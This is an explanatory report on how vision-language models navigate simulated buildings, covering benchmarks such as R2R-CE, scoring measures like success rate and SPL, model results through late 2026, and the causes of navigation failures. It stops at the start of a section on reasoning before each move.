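# How vision-language models navigate 3D environments: why step-by-step movement is hard and what waypoints change

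## What does it mean for a vision-language model to navigate a 3D environment?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. To navigate, it has to move a body to a place a person has requested, relying mainly on a camera to perceive its surroundings. The body can be a robot on wheels or legs, but in most published tests it is simulated and moves through a digital copy of a building. Because a VLM produces only text, some of that text must name an action. A program wrapped around the model reads the text, carries out the action and provides a new image.

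Researchers mostly call this problem vision-and-language navigation. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) gave it its current form in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, where an agent starts somewhere in a building it has never seen and follows written directions. One example leads upstairs, past a piano and through an archway, and ends beside some moose antlers on a wall.

Navigation consists of planning and motor control. Planning is deciding where to go, in what order, and when to stop. Motor control is making the movements needed to reach a chosen place or follow a chosen direction without getting stuck. The designer of a navigation system has to decide which part the VLM will do, and a success score is hard to interpret without knowing that decision.

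### Looking, choosing, moving

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, built a nearly minimal navigation loop by giving general-purpose models two tools. The first returns a single picture from a forward-facing camera. The second executes a list of up to 50 small movements, then reports how many it executed and how many remain in the budget. It doesn't return a picture, so the model has to call the first tool to see the result of its movements. A short briefing states the directions to follow, the available movements and the conditions for success. The model then looks, decides and moves repeatedly until it issues a stop.

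No single image shows the whole situation. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by treating navigation as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each time *t*, the agent is in a state *s_t*, which is its position and heading in the building. Instead of this state, the agent receives an observation *o_t*, usually a camera image. It then chooses an action *a_t*, which leads to a new state. It chooses according to a policy, written π(*a_t* | *o_≤t*, *I*), which depends on the instruction *I* and every observation so far.

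An agent usually has to remember earlier views because the current one is rarely enough to navigate by. A camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a quarter of the horizon, and even a full panorama can't show what is behind the walls. An image also doesn't record where the camera stood, and two bedrooms off the same hotel corridor can look almost alike. Anderson, Wu and colleagues trained a network that compressed earlier views into an internal memory. A general-purpose VLM can keep them in its input instead. One program that Zhou and colleagues tested resends the entire history, including images, with every call to the model.

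### Four levels of action

A designer can have a model act at several levels, and a short trip shows how much they differ. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must go down a hall, turn left at a wooden desk, continue to the kitchen and stop by the kettle. Suppose the hall is 5 m long and the stretch after the desk is 4 m.

At the highest level, the model only names a destination. It outputs "the kettle in the kitchen" once, and other software finds the kitchen, picks the route and drives the robot there. Working systems tend to split the work into smaller parts. In one that Zhou and colleagues describe, a general model acts as planner and repeatedly calls Qwen-RobotNav, a network trained on navigation data, changing the kind of task it sets during the trip.

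One level down, the model chooses waypoints. A waypoint is a place the agent can choose to go to, and other software then carries out the movement. A set-up that uses waypoints instead of having the model issue small movements is called a waypoint interface. A waypoint can be just a distance and a heading relative to the agent's body. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the model sees four views (left, front, right, back) with up to five numbered green circles on the floor, and it answers with a number. If the circles are a little over 2 m apart along the route, the kitchen trip takes four choices and a stop. The model doesn't have to work out how far to turn, but it must still recognise the desk, pick the circle to its left and judge when the kettle is close enough.

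Primitive actions are lower-level still. Each is one small fixed movement, such as "forward 0.25 m" or "turn left 15 degrees". The kitchen trip now takes 43 actions: 20 steps forward, six left turns to rotate 90 degrees, 16 more steps forward and a stop. That count assumes the model knows the distances and hits nothing on the way, but in practice it has to estimate the distances from images and correct itself. It can send several actions at once, but then it doesn't see what happens between them.

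The lowest level is continuous control, in which the system outputs a speed and a rate of turn many times a second. At half a metre per second, the robot would take 18 seconds to cover the 9 m, not counting the turn. Zhou and colleagues describe a trained system, DualVLN, that splits the job into three layers. A VLM picks a target point in the image about twice a second, a faster network turns that point into a short path 30 times a second, and a controller follows the path at 200 updates a second. The kitchen trip would therefore take about 36 target points, 540 short paths and 3,600 controller updates. General-purpose VLMs are far too slow for the bottom layer. Calls to the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the same study took 3 to 7 seconds each, during which the robot would have rolled 1.5 to 3.5 m.

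The boundaries between these levels are less firm than the list suggests. In *Waypoint Models for Instruction-guided Navigation in Continuous Environments*, Krantz, Gokaslan and colleagues (2021) trained networks whose actions ranged from small fixed steps to freely placed waypoints up to 4 m away. The choice matters in practice because a robot that moves in primitive actions constantly stops and starts, which is slow, wears the hardware and adds error to its estimate of its position. Pairing waypoints with smooth motion cut the estimated time to complete a route by a factor of 2.2 on the small wheeled robot they had profiled.

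### Simulated buildings and the tasks set in them

Much of this research uses Habitat, a simulator that loads a 3D model of a building, renders what a camera would see from any point in it, moves a simulated body and checks for collisions (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019, *Habitat*). The body is an upright cylinder 0.2 m across and 1.5 m tall. If it hits a wall at an angle, it can slide along the wall, so a command to move forward 0.25 m may not leave it 0.25 m ahead.

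For tasks that involve following directions, the buildings loaded into Habitat usually come from Matterport3D, a collection of scans of 90 real interiors, including houses, hotels, offices and churches. The scans capture details such as wallpaper and coffee mugs, but Anderson, Wu and colleagues noted that most of the homes are very tidy, often luxurious, and almost empty of people and animals.

A simulator also holds privileged information, facts that a real robot would have to work out, such as the full map or the agent's exact position. The experimenter decides whether any of it reaches the model. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the simulator sent shortest-path readings to the connecting program, which discarded them.

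The AI2-THOR simulator has 120 scenes, which 3D artists modelled by hand from reference photographs (*AI2-THOR*, 2017). The scenes are kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. An agent can push objects and change their state, which made the simulator popular for household chores. But each of these original scenes is a single room, so an agent can't travel from a hall to a kitchen.

Two tasks matter most for what follows. In the first, the agent follows a route described in text, and the hard part is matching phrases to what the camera shows. In the second, the agent gets only the name of a kind of object, such as "sink", and must find one. It has to search using general knowledge of where people keep things and avoid going over the same rooms twice. In their briefing for this task, Zhou and colleagues tell the model that any instance of the object counts and that it must finish within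 about 1 m of it.

### The rules of R2R-CE

Anderson, Wu and colleagues collected 21,567 navigation instructions, averaging 29 words each, to form the Room-to-Room (R2R) dataset. In the original R2R task, the agent moves on a navigation graph, a fixed set of standing points joined by lines that mark which moves are possible. An average building has 117 points, about 2.25 m apart, and each move replaces the view from one point with the view from the next.

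Krantz and colleagues objected in 2020 that the graph gives away too much. It hands the agent a layout of a supposedly unknown building, moves it flawlessly past obstacles and tells it exactly where it is. They transferred the routes into Habitat, where a body can stand on any free patch of floor. Only 77% of the routes survived the move; most of the others crossed holes in the scans or furniture that someone had shifted between one photograph and the next. The result is R2R-CE, where CE stands for "continuous environments". Its usual rules are short:

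- The agent has four actions: forward 0.25 m, turn left 15 degrees, turn right 15 degrees, and stop.
- It may take at most 500 actions.
- It succeeds only if it issues the stop action within 3 m of the goal.

The original camera faces forward with a 90-degree field of view. Many later systems widen this to a panorama. *DREAMWALKER* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) does so but otherwise keeps the same rules. The reference routes average about 56 actions, compared with four to six hops on the graph, so the budget leaves plenty of room for looking around and going back.

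Two features of the stopping rule were already part of the original Room-to-Room task. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group's recommendations for testing such systems, argues for both. First, the agent must declare that it has arrived, because it may pass through the goal without detecting it. Second, the 3 m limit is a geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route a body can travel, which the simulator computes from its map. A spot just behind the kitchen wall may be 1 m from the kettle in a straight line but 12 m away on foot.

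The standard test set for unseen buildings contains 1,839 episodes in 11 buildings. Running a commercial VLM through all of them is expensive, and most tests of zero-shot agents (models the testers use as supplied, without training them on the task) use far fewer. *Open-Nav* (2024) introduced a random sample of about 100 episodes, which later groups, including Zhou and colleagues, have reused as a fixed set. The routes in this sample average 9.0 m.

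A sample of 100 episodes gives only a rough estimate. If the episodes were independent, a success rate near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way, compared with about 2 points on the full set. The real margins are wider because episodes in the same building share its peculiarities. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), which uses the full set, computes its intervals by resampling whole buildings, presumably for this reason. Comparing two systems on the same 100 episodes is somewhat more reliable, since an unlucky draw of hard routes lowers both scores.

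### Scoring a trip

Success rate (SR) is the share of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to the goal. Every failure counts as zero, however far the agent is from the goal. For one model, Zhou and colleagues logged a failure that ended 3.03 m from the goal and another that ended 34 m away. Navigation error (NE) captures this difference by measuring the distance in metres between the agent's final position and the goal, averaged over episodes.

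Oracle success rate (OSR) is the share of trips in which the agent came within 3 m of the goal at any point, wherever it stopped. The gap between OSR and SR measures how often an agent came close enough to the goal but stopped too far away. People sometimes do this too: when Anderson, Wu and colleagues had crowd workers follow the instructions on the navigation graph, their SR was 86.4% and their OSR was 90.2%.

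None of these numbers reflects how directly the agent travelled. For that, the 2018 working group proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ S × L / max(P, L)

N is the number of episodes and the sum runs over all of them. S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and P is the distance the agent actually travelled. Take three episodes:

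| Episode | S | L | P | S × L / max(P, L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 m | 12.5 m | 0.80 |
| Second | 1 | 8 m | 8 m | 1.00 |
| Third | 0 | any | any | 0 |

Two successes in three give an SR of 67%. The SPL is 1.80 / 3 = 0.60, which many papers print as 60. An agent may stop up to 3 m short of the goal and so travel less than L, and the max in the formula keeps such an episode from scoring above 1. Stopping early can also offset a small detour. On a 9 m route, an agent that takes a detour adding 2 m and then stops 2 m early still scores 1.

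SPL combines success and path efficiency in one score, though one may want to keep them apart. As Anderson and colleagues point out in the 2018 recommendations, an agent that always succeeds but walks twice the necessary distance scores 0.5, and so does an agent that walks perfectly half the time and fails the other half. Papers should therefore report SPL alongside SR. SPL also ignores actions that add no distance. A full turn on the spot uses 24 of the 500 primitive actions in the budget but doesn't lower SPL, which matters when the rival system receives a panorama without having to turn. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that SPL rewards tight turns around obstacles, which a moving robot would have to brake for, so the shortest route is often not the fastest. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against comparing SPL between datasets whose routes differ much in length, because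 SPL tolerates more extra distance on a long route than on a short one.

When the task is to follow directions, all four measures are incomplete because they cover where the agent ended up and how far it walked, but not whether it took the route the text described. An agent that ignores the wooden desk and reaches the kettle through the dining room still succeeds. Some papers add normalized dynamic time warping, which compares the agent's path with the reference route. *From Instruction Following to Cognitive Navigation* (2026) lists it among the standard measures.

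The weak point in evaluating object search is the definition of success. The evaluator counts a search as successful only if the agent stops within a set distance of certain marked viewpoints around an object that an annotator has labelled. Zhou and colleagues report that an agent looking for a television stopped in front of one but failed because nobody had labelled that television. They also had a volunteer do 100 searches in Matterport3D buildings, and the volunteer judged more than 95% of them successful. The evaluator counted 71% as successful with a tolerance of 1 m, and 29% with the original evaluator's tolerance of 0.1 m.

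## How well do models navigate with small movements, and how has that changed?

One research group has given successive generations of models the same navigation test, and the scores have risen steeply. In early 2025, the best general-purpose model reached a named object in a single simulated room in about six of ten attempts. By October 2026, the best models were following written directions through whole buildings and stopping in the right place more than eight times in ten, using one camera and the four primitive actions of R2R-CE. These two results come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

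### Short trips in single rooms, February 2025

*EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 300 navigation tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator whose original scenes are single rooms. Each task names or describes an object, such as a laptop, and the agent has 20 steps to get close to it. The agent has eight actions: move forward, back, left or right, turn left or right, and tilt the camera up or down.

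Apart from the tight step limit, the rules were lenient. The simulator reported whether each action had worked, so the agent knew when it had hit something. A task also ended in success as soon as the agent came close enough, so it didn't have to judge when it had arrived, which R2R-CE requires.

GPT-4o came first with 57.7%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open-weight InternVL2.5-38B-MPO tied for second at 48.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 44.7%, and the weakest model scored 13.0%. In 60 of the tasks the object was out of view at the start, and most models did much worse on these. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 66.7% on the basic tasks to 26.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 56.7% to 5.0%. GPT-4o scored 55.0% on both groups, which accounts for a good part of its lead.

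Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without images, giving it only the text and reports of failed moves. Its success rate fell to 17.4%, and to zero when the object started out of view, so vision clearly mattered. But some of the tasks required very little navigation, since the model could complete them without images, presumably by walking ahead and reacting to collisions. Two of the small models scored below 17.4% even with images.

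Models of that time handled a series of earlier images poorly, so the agent usually received only the current image. An agent that can't use its earlier views has little chance on a route through several rooms.

### One camera and four movements, July to October 2026

Zhou and colleagues first posted their minimal-interface study in July 2026. The latest version, from October, compares 14 models on six benchmarks and lists R2R-CE scores for 19. The models run inside Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source mini-swe-agent, which were built for writing software and contain nothing designed for navigation.

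The agent has only the two tools described earlier, one for taking a picture and one for moving. It gets no map, depth reading, position or panorama, and no signal when it hits something. If a chair blocks a forward step, the agent can find out only by comparing pictures. Each episode starts in a fresh session, so nothing the model learned about a building carries over to the next route. An episode is limited to the usual 500 actions, 40 minutes and, in most runs, 200 model calls.

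In the 14-model comparison, R2R-CE success ran from 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 83.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. A human tester who used the same interface on the same 100 episodes reached 94%. Most model scores are averages over three runs of the 100-episode sample. Arranged by product line, they show how much changed from one release to the next:

| Model line | R2R-CE success rate, older to newer |
|---|---|
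| Claude Opus | 4.8: 55.7%; 5: 70.7%; 5.5: 82.3% |
| Claude Fable | 5: 68.3%; 5.1: 83.0% |
| GPT Sol | 5.6: 56.7%; 6: 69.7%; 6.1: 75.0% |
| GPT Luna | 5.6: 38.0%; 6: 40.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 3.5: 41.3%; 3.6: 50.0%; 3.7: 52.0% |

GPT-6 Astra, which has no predecessor in the study, scored 75.7%. The larger models improved a lot, while Luna, OpenAI's low-priced line, improved very little. Much smaller models can hardly do the task. In an earlier version of the study, Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters scored 5% and 7% with the same two tools. The ability therefore comes almost entirely from the model rather than the interface.

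Some of the improvement may come from the programs that ran the models, which changed during the study. When Claude Opus 5 ran, the Claude program re-sent every earlier image with each call. By the time of Opus 5.5, a newer build sent less than a third as much input per call, which could explain some of the 12-point gain. The Sol models ran in a different program and also improved, by 18 points over two releases, so the general trend doesn't depend on Anthropic's software.

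The Qwen scores have a different problem. Each call to the server that hosted these models took 11 to 19 seconds, and between 14% and 23% of their episodes ended at a limit on time or calls, which counts as a failure. Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.3%, with 21% of its episodes cut off. If all of those episodes had succeeded, it would have scored 77%. The slow server's effect is surely smaller than that, since a long episode has often gone wrong already, but the published score probably understates the model's ability.

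With one exception, the vendors' "reasoning effort" setting mattered less than the choice of model. Zhou and colleagues raised the setting for eight combinations of model and program. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 68.3% to 78%, and its average time per episode rose from 379 to 633 seconds. The other seven changes ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 6. The high-effort scores come from single runs, so changes of that size may be noise. Single runs can be off by more than that, as when Qwen3.7-Plus scored 42% in an early run but averaged 52.0% over three runs in the October version.

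The newer models also need fewer calls per episode. On 39 episodes that five of the strongest models solved in every run, Claude Sonnet 5 made 88 calls on average, Opus 5 made 43, Opus 5.5 made 26 and GPT-6 Astra made 20. The newer models seem to waste fewer calls on wrong turns and repeated checks. Larger movements per call aren't the main reason, since nearly all the models issue between two and four primitive actions per call. Opus 5.5 takes 108 seconds per episode at a list price of 21 cents, compared with 446 seconds and about three dollars for Sonnet 5, though the change of program explains part of the price difference. Even 108 seconds is very slow for routes that average 9 m.

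Models have also improved at controlling robots. In Anthropic's trials, a combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, although reliability remained a weakness. The October version of the R2R-CE results doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current models may already exceed 83%.

### How the scores compare with trained policies

Trained policies, which are models trained on navigation data to output movements directly, have also improved. In a comparison table that Zhou and colleagues compiled from published results, the success rate on R2R-CE rises from 37% for NaVid (2024) to 57% for StreamVLN (2025) and 72% for Qwen-RobotNav (2026). The best general-purpose models have scored higher than all three, although the testers gave them no navigation training.

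Claude Fable 5.1's 11-point lead over Qwen-RobotNav is not a reliable measure of the difference between them, because the trained systems ran on the full set of 1,839 episodes and the general models ran on a sample of 100. No trained system in the table was tested on the sample, so the table doesn't show whether those 100 routes are easier than the rest. The sensors also differ. Qwen-RobotNav sees a panorama and ABot-N1, another trained system, has three cameras, which should make the task easier for them. Some entries also move differently. Robostral, for example, walks between predicted waypoints using Habitat's own path planner, so the simulator's software finds the way around the furniture.

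The closest to a fair comparison is with AgenticNav, an untrained system that gives a general model a panorama, depth readings, a map and a visual memory. Its developers report 55% with GPT-5.5 on the same 100 episodes. With the minimal interface, GPT-5.5 scored 52% in mini-swe-agent and 45% in Codex in the early single runs. The extra equipment therefore added 3 to 10 percentage points, and a 3-point difference is well within the noise.

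SPL adds something that success rates hide. Dividing SPL by SR gives the average directness of the successful trips, where 1 means the agent never travelled further than the shortest path. The Claude scores here come from an earlier version of the study, in which Fable 5 at maximum effort was the strongest entry:

| System | Camera | Episodes | SR | SPL | SPL ÷ SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav, trained | panorama | full set | 72% | 66.6 | 0.93 |
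| ABot-N1, trained | three cameras | full set | 71% | 67.5 | 0.95 |
| OmniNav, trained | one camera | full set | 70% | 66.1 | 0.94 |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | one camera | sample of 100 | 78% | 65.3 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5 | one camera | sample of 100 | 70.7% | 55.2 | 0.78 |
| Human tester | one camera | sample of 100 | 94% | 80.8 | 0.86 |

When the trained policies succeed, they walk almost the shortest route. The general models and the human take longer routes. One likely reason is that an agent that recovers from a wrong turn can still succeed, but its longer route lowers the ratio, whereas an agent that can't recover fails, and failures don't affect the ratio. If so, the general models' low ratio partly reflects their ability to correct mistakes. But they also make detours that a trained policy would avoid, and on a robot each detour uses time and battery power.

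### Longer routes, other simulators and questions

RxR-CE is a related benchmark with longer routes and more detailed directions. GPT-6 Astra scored 89% on it, and the human tester scored 83%. With 100 episodes each, the 6-point difference is too small to show that the model is better than this one person, let alone people in general. Still, the model did better here than on the shorter routes of R2R-CE, while the human did worse. Detailed directions leave less to guess, and the model may benefit from them more than a person does because it uses every clause.

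An earlier version of the study was more pessimistic about long routes. In that version, Claude Fable 5 scored 70% on R2R-CE but 26% on RxR-CE, and Zhou and colleagues described long trips as a ceiling on what such agents could do. GPT-6 Astra's score has made that description out of date, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the model. Astra leads Fable 5 by only about 7 points on R2R-CE but by 63 on RxR-CE. Some change in the set-up between the versions probably contributed, so the two RxR-CE scores are poor evidence of how fast models improved.

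The earlier version also included tests on the benchmark from *VLNVerse* (2025), which is built on a newer simulator, Nvidia's Isaac Sim. Isaac Sim models the robot's mechanics and collisions instead of moving a weightless camera. With primitive actions, Fable 5 successfully followed 84% of the detailed directions and Claude Sonnet 5 followed 78%. Qwen-RobotNav reports about 64%.

On HM-EQA, the agent explores a building and then answers a multiple-choice question about it. The minimal interface reached 76%, about the same as the 76.7% reported for Qwen-RobotNav under a general-purpose planner. This test is more forgiving than the others because guessing among the four options would score 25%, and an agent that has used up its movements can still answer.

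### Finding an object that nobody labelled

The other three benchmarks ask the agent to find an object of a given kind, and their scoring is unreliable. The evaluator can reject a stop beside the right object, as with the unlabelled television described earlier.

In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped beside a kitchen island with the labelled sink in view. The accepted viewpoints lay on the other sides of the island, 1.61 m away by the shortest path, so the evaluator recorded a failure.

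The tolerance matters as much in HM3D, a later collection of scanned buildings, as it did in Matterport3D. A volunteer did 100 searches in HM3D and claimed success in more than 95% of them. The evaluator counted 43% of the searches as successful with the original tolerance of 0.1 m, 79% with 0.25 m and 85% with 1 m.

To estimate how often label errors affected the models' results, Zhou and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 up to three of the last images before each stop and asked whether the target was visible. They did not tell it which model had been navigating or how far away the evaluator had placed the goal. Across 48 runs, it screened 953 stops. It judged the target visible in 699 and not visible in 129, and was unsure about the other 125.

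No human checked these verdicts independently. A visible object may also be across the room, so that the agent found it but didn't walk up to it. The ordinary score is therefore probably too low, and the score that also counts visible targets is probably too high. The two scores were 85% and 97% for the HM3D volunteer, and 71% and 85% for the Matterport3D volunteer.

The same problem makes comparisons with published object-search results unreliable. Zhou and colleagues use the 1 m tolerance for their own agents but report other groups' scores unchanged, so any lead over an older system could come partly from the looser tolerance.

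### How far 83% reaches

Running a model three times shows how much its behaviour varies on the same routes, but not how it would do on different ones. For a success rate of 83% on 100 independent episodes, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. So Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are effectively tied, while the 11-point gap to the human tester is probably not due to chance.

The episodes aren't independent. In one Opus 5.5 run with 18 failures, 11 were in three buildings, and the model failed on nine of those 18 routes in all three runs. A sample with fewer routes through those buildings would have produced a noticeably higher score, and repeating the same routes wouldn't show how much the score depends on which ones were sampled.

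The human success rate of 94% comes from one tester. Crowd workers who followed R2R directions on the navigation graph in 2017 succeeded 86.4% of the time. They used different controls and followed different routes, but the gap is still a reason not to treat 94% as the human level. The best models would look almost equal to people if compared with the crowd workers.

Training data is a harder problem because the Matterport3D scans and the R2R directions have been public for years. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model's original training may have included navigation data. A model that had learned the layout of a test building would have an advantage there that it wouldn't have in a new building. Fable 5's 84% in the newer VLNVerse scenes is mildly reassuring, but a model released in 2026 could have seen those as well. Tests on private scans that have never been online would better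 measure how well models navigate unfamiliar buildings.

Even a reliable score on a benchmark with a fixed menu of movements would apply to an idealised robot. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such benchmarks differ markedly from the real world, where a robot has to decide how far to move and turn.

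## Why does moving step by step go wrong?

The causes have changed as models have improved. Models released between 2023 and 2025 often failed at the movement itself. They misjudged angles and distances, ran into furniture or circled the same few spots. Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model that navigates much better, more often fails by picking a wrong doorway or landmark and never going back to try another. It still has some of the older problems, though, and can push against an obstacle for a hundred steps without detecting that it is stuck.

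### One skill at a time

A failed trip doesn't show which skill was missing. Peng and colleagues built their benchmark, NativeEmbodied, to separate the skills. It has 1,085 tasks in AI2-THOR rooms, and they ran 15 models of 2023 to 2025 on it. At each turn the agent receives one camera image and answers with one movement, setting the distance or angle itself. Four kinds of task isolate one skill each:

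- Perception: list every object in view, where it is relative to the agent, and what it stands on or in.
- Aiming: turn and tilt the camera until a nearby, visible object is in the centre of the image.
- Navigation: start in the corner farthest from a visible object and get within 1 m of it in 15 steps.
- Planning: carry out a household task using ready-made commands that replace the small movements.

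Other tasks combine these skills. In the search task, the agent has to find an object, walk up to it and put a crosshair on it. The table gives results for seven of the models. The perception score is F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of actual items that the model listed. The other columns are success rates.

| Model | Perception (F1) | Aiming | Navigation | Planning | Search |
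|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.0 | 64.2% | 63.2% | 72.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 45.1% | 41.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.6 | 39.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8 | 36.4% | 27.8% | 67.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 7.5% | 50.0% | 58.6% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.8 | 9.8% | 47.9% | 55.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.4 | 12.7% | 61.1% | 37.8% | 2.0% |

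The columns measure different things on different tasks, so it is safer to compare models within a column than across columns. Perception scores vary little, from 67 to 84 across all 15 models, while aiming scores range from 4% to 64%. A model can also plan well but move poorly, or the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4 planned almost as well as Claude Opus 4 but reached the object about half as often, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B came second in navigation with a planning score far below those of the proprietary models.

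Peng and colleagues then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet help with one skill at a time while it worked on the combined tasks. A written description of what was in view, generated from the simulator's labels, barely helped. In the search task, a command that pointed the camera at a visible target helped most, and teleporting to the target also helped. In the tasks of answering questions about a room and putting objects away, the model did better with teleporting and with a ready-made list of subtasks, so planning held it back as well as movement.

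This suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already recognise most of what it saw. It is weaker evidence about how well the model judged distance, because the simulator's labels mark which pixels belong to which object, and a description based on them may not include the object's distance. Teleporting also removes several difficulties at once, since the agent no longer has to estimate the distance, steer around a table or remember where the target was. The result also comes from a single 2024 model with a very low aiming score, and a model like o3 would presumably gain less from automatic aiming.

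### Distance, angle and layout

Instructions that depend more on geometry than on landmarks are especially hard. *NavSpace* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,228 of them and tested 22 agents, which moved in steps of 0.25 m and turns of 30 degrees. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5, had an average success rate of 14.2%. An agent that chose its moves at random, in the same proportions as the reference routes, reached 8.3%.

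The worst results came from instructions that spell out the movement. In one example, the agent must turn right 180 degrees, go 1 m, turn left 90 degrees, go 5 m, turn clockwise 90 degrees, go 7.5 m and stop. GPT-5 succeeded on 3.0% of such instructions, slightly less than the random agent's 3.5%. The agent had to finish within 1 m of the target, which is strict, but a simple program could follow the example without visual input by counting out 66 moves and then stopping. GPT-5 chose one move at a time, so losing count probably hurt its performance as much as misjudging distance did.

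When Yang and colleagues questioned GPT-5 about trips it had failed, it sometimes gave a correct distance or direction that its actions had contradicted. A model can evidently answer a spatial question correctly and still not use the answer when it moves. GPT-5's descriptions of the scene also changed from one image to the next.

Choosing a movement also involves predicting what will change. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su et al., 2026) tests a form of this with 3,862 questions about 182 scanned indoor scenes. The model sees photographs of a room, reads that an object moves or disappears or that the whole room rotates, and answers a question about the new arrangement without seeing it. About a third of the questions involve no change and serve as a baseline. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for guessing. Six models specially trained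 on spatial tasks scored 25.7% to 29.1%, about the same as guessing.

The proprietary models in that experiment gained 30.7 percentage points on average when they were also given a text description of the 3D layout and didn't have to work it out from the photographs. This fits well with the NativeEmbodied result. A list of visible objects gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet little new information, whereas models struggle to work out from images where objects are in space.

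It is less clear how well these results apply to navigation, where an agent usually changes its own viewpoint and not the positions of objects. The questions closest to turning on the spot are those in which the whole room rotates. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69.4% on these, compared with 45.3% when a single object changed. The overall score also doesn't reliably predict success on R2R-CE. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked above Claude Sonnet 5 on SpaceCast-Bench but did much worse in Zhou and colleagues' navigation tests (38.0% against 51.3%). Li and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 5.5 or any Fable or GPT-6 model, so their 58.0% doesn't show the limit of what models could do in late 2026.

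### Are flat training images to blame?

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied-Navigator* that these weaknesses arise because VLMs learn mostly from flat images paired with text and so never properly learn 3D geometry. To support this, they trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 90,000 trajectories. One version points at a pixel in the camera image, and software converts the pixel into a place to go. It succeeded on 55.7% of R2R-CE episodes. The other version has to state the place in metres and succeeded on 30.9%.

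That is a large gap, but the pointing version never has to estimate a distance, because the software converts the pixel using a depth map, which is exact in the simulator. The experiment shows that this model finds it hard to learn to estimate distances, but not that flat training images are the reason.

Captions may matter as much as the images. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, tested 18 early models on photographs that differ only in how the objects are arranged, such as a dog under a table and the same dog on top of it. All the models did poorly, and one that came close to human scores on a standard question-answering test got only 56% right. The researchers found that LAION-2B, a widely used collection of captioned images, contains little reliable information about spatial relations. This suggests a shortage of useful text, a separate problem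 from the flatness of images. But giving more weight to examples with prepositions didn't solve the problem, nor did extra training on the researchers' own photographs.

Later results weaken the case that the problem lies in how the model processes images. Li and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on SpaceCast-Bench from 34.0% to 65.7% with extra training that left the image-processing part of the model unchanged. That part must already have been passing on much spatial information that the rest of the model wasn't using. Some of the gain probably came from familiarity with the question format, since the average score on six other spatial tests rose by only 4.6 points.

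The best general-purpose models now exceed 80% on R2R-CE with one ordinary camera and no depth sensor, and the human tester reached 94% using the same flat pictures, so flat input is not a major obstacle. Training on flat images could still be a problem. The newer models' results don't rule this out, because their makers don't publish the training data, which may include video or 3D scenes. Flat training data is a plausible cause of poor distance estimates in older models, but there is little evidence that it is the root cause.

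### Losing track of the route

To follow directions, an agent has to know which parts it has already completed. *NavBench* (2025) tests this separately from movement. The model sees the views along a partly completed route and the full directions, split into numbered parts, and has to name the last part completed. GPT-4o scored 42.9%, GPT-4o mini 29.9%, and the open-weight models between 21.3% and 31.2%. Guessing would score 25.4%. Volunteers scored 79% on a smaller set of 100 questions.

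A related test in NavBench shows a complete route and offers five sets of directions, only one of which is correct. Most models easily rejected directions for an unrelated route, but all of them did poorly when the wrong answer contained the right steps in the wrong order.

Poor tracking can trap an agent in a loop. *VLN-MME* (Zhao, Zhou and Wu, 2025) analysed 131 errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and attributed 106 of them to looping. The model's input included a record of its earlier moves that was rarely too long for it to take in, so it had the information it needed to notice the loop but didn't use it.

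In both of these studies the agent moves between points on a navigation graph, so tracking can be poor even when each movement is large. Small movements probably make it worse, because a route that takes four to six hops on the graph takes about 56 primitive actions. The agent then has to interpret a much longer record that contains many nearly identical views.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 25 routes on which every open-weight model had failed. It completed 52% of them when it could ask a newer model for help if it was looping or had entered the wrong region, but at most 16% when it was instead shown up to three examples of typical failures. Letting it ask for help at those points was generous, because an agent working alone often can't tell that it is in the wrong region.

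Deciding when to stop depends on the same kind of tracking. *HumanCLAW* (2026), a test in which models control a simulated body with arms and legs, attributes nearly two-thirds of navigation failures to the agent misjudging where its body is relative to the target. Some agents keep moving after they arrive, and others stop too soon. HumanCLAW's tolerance is only 0.2 m, so many of these stops would count as successes under R2R-CE's 3 m rule.

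### Reasoning before each move

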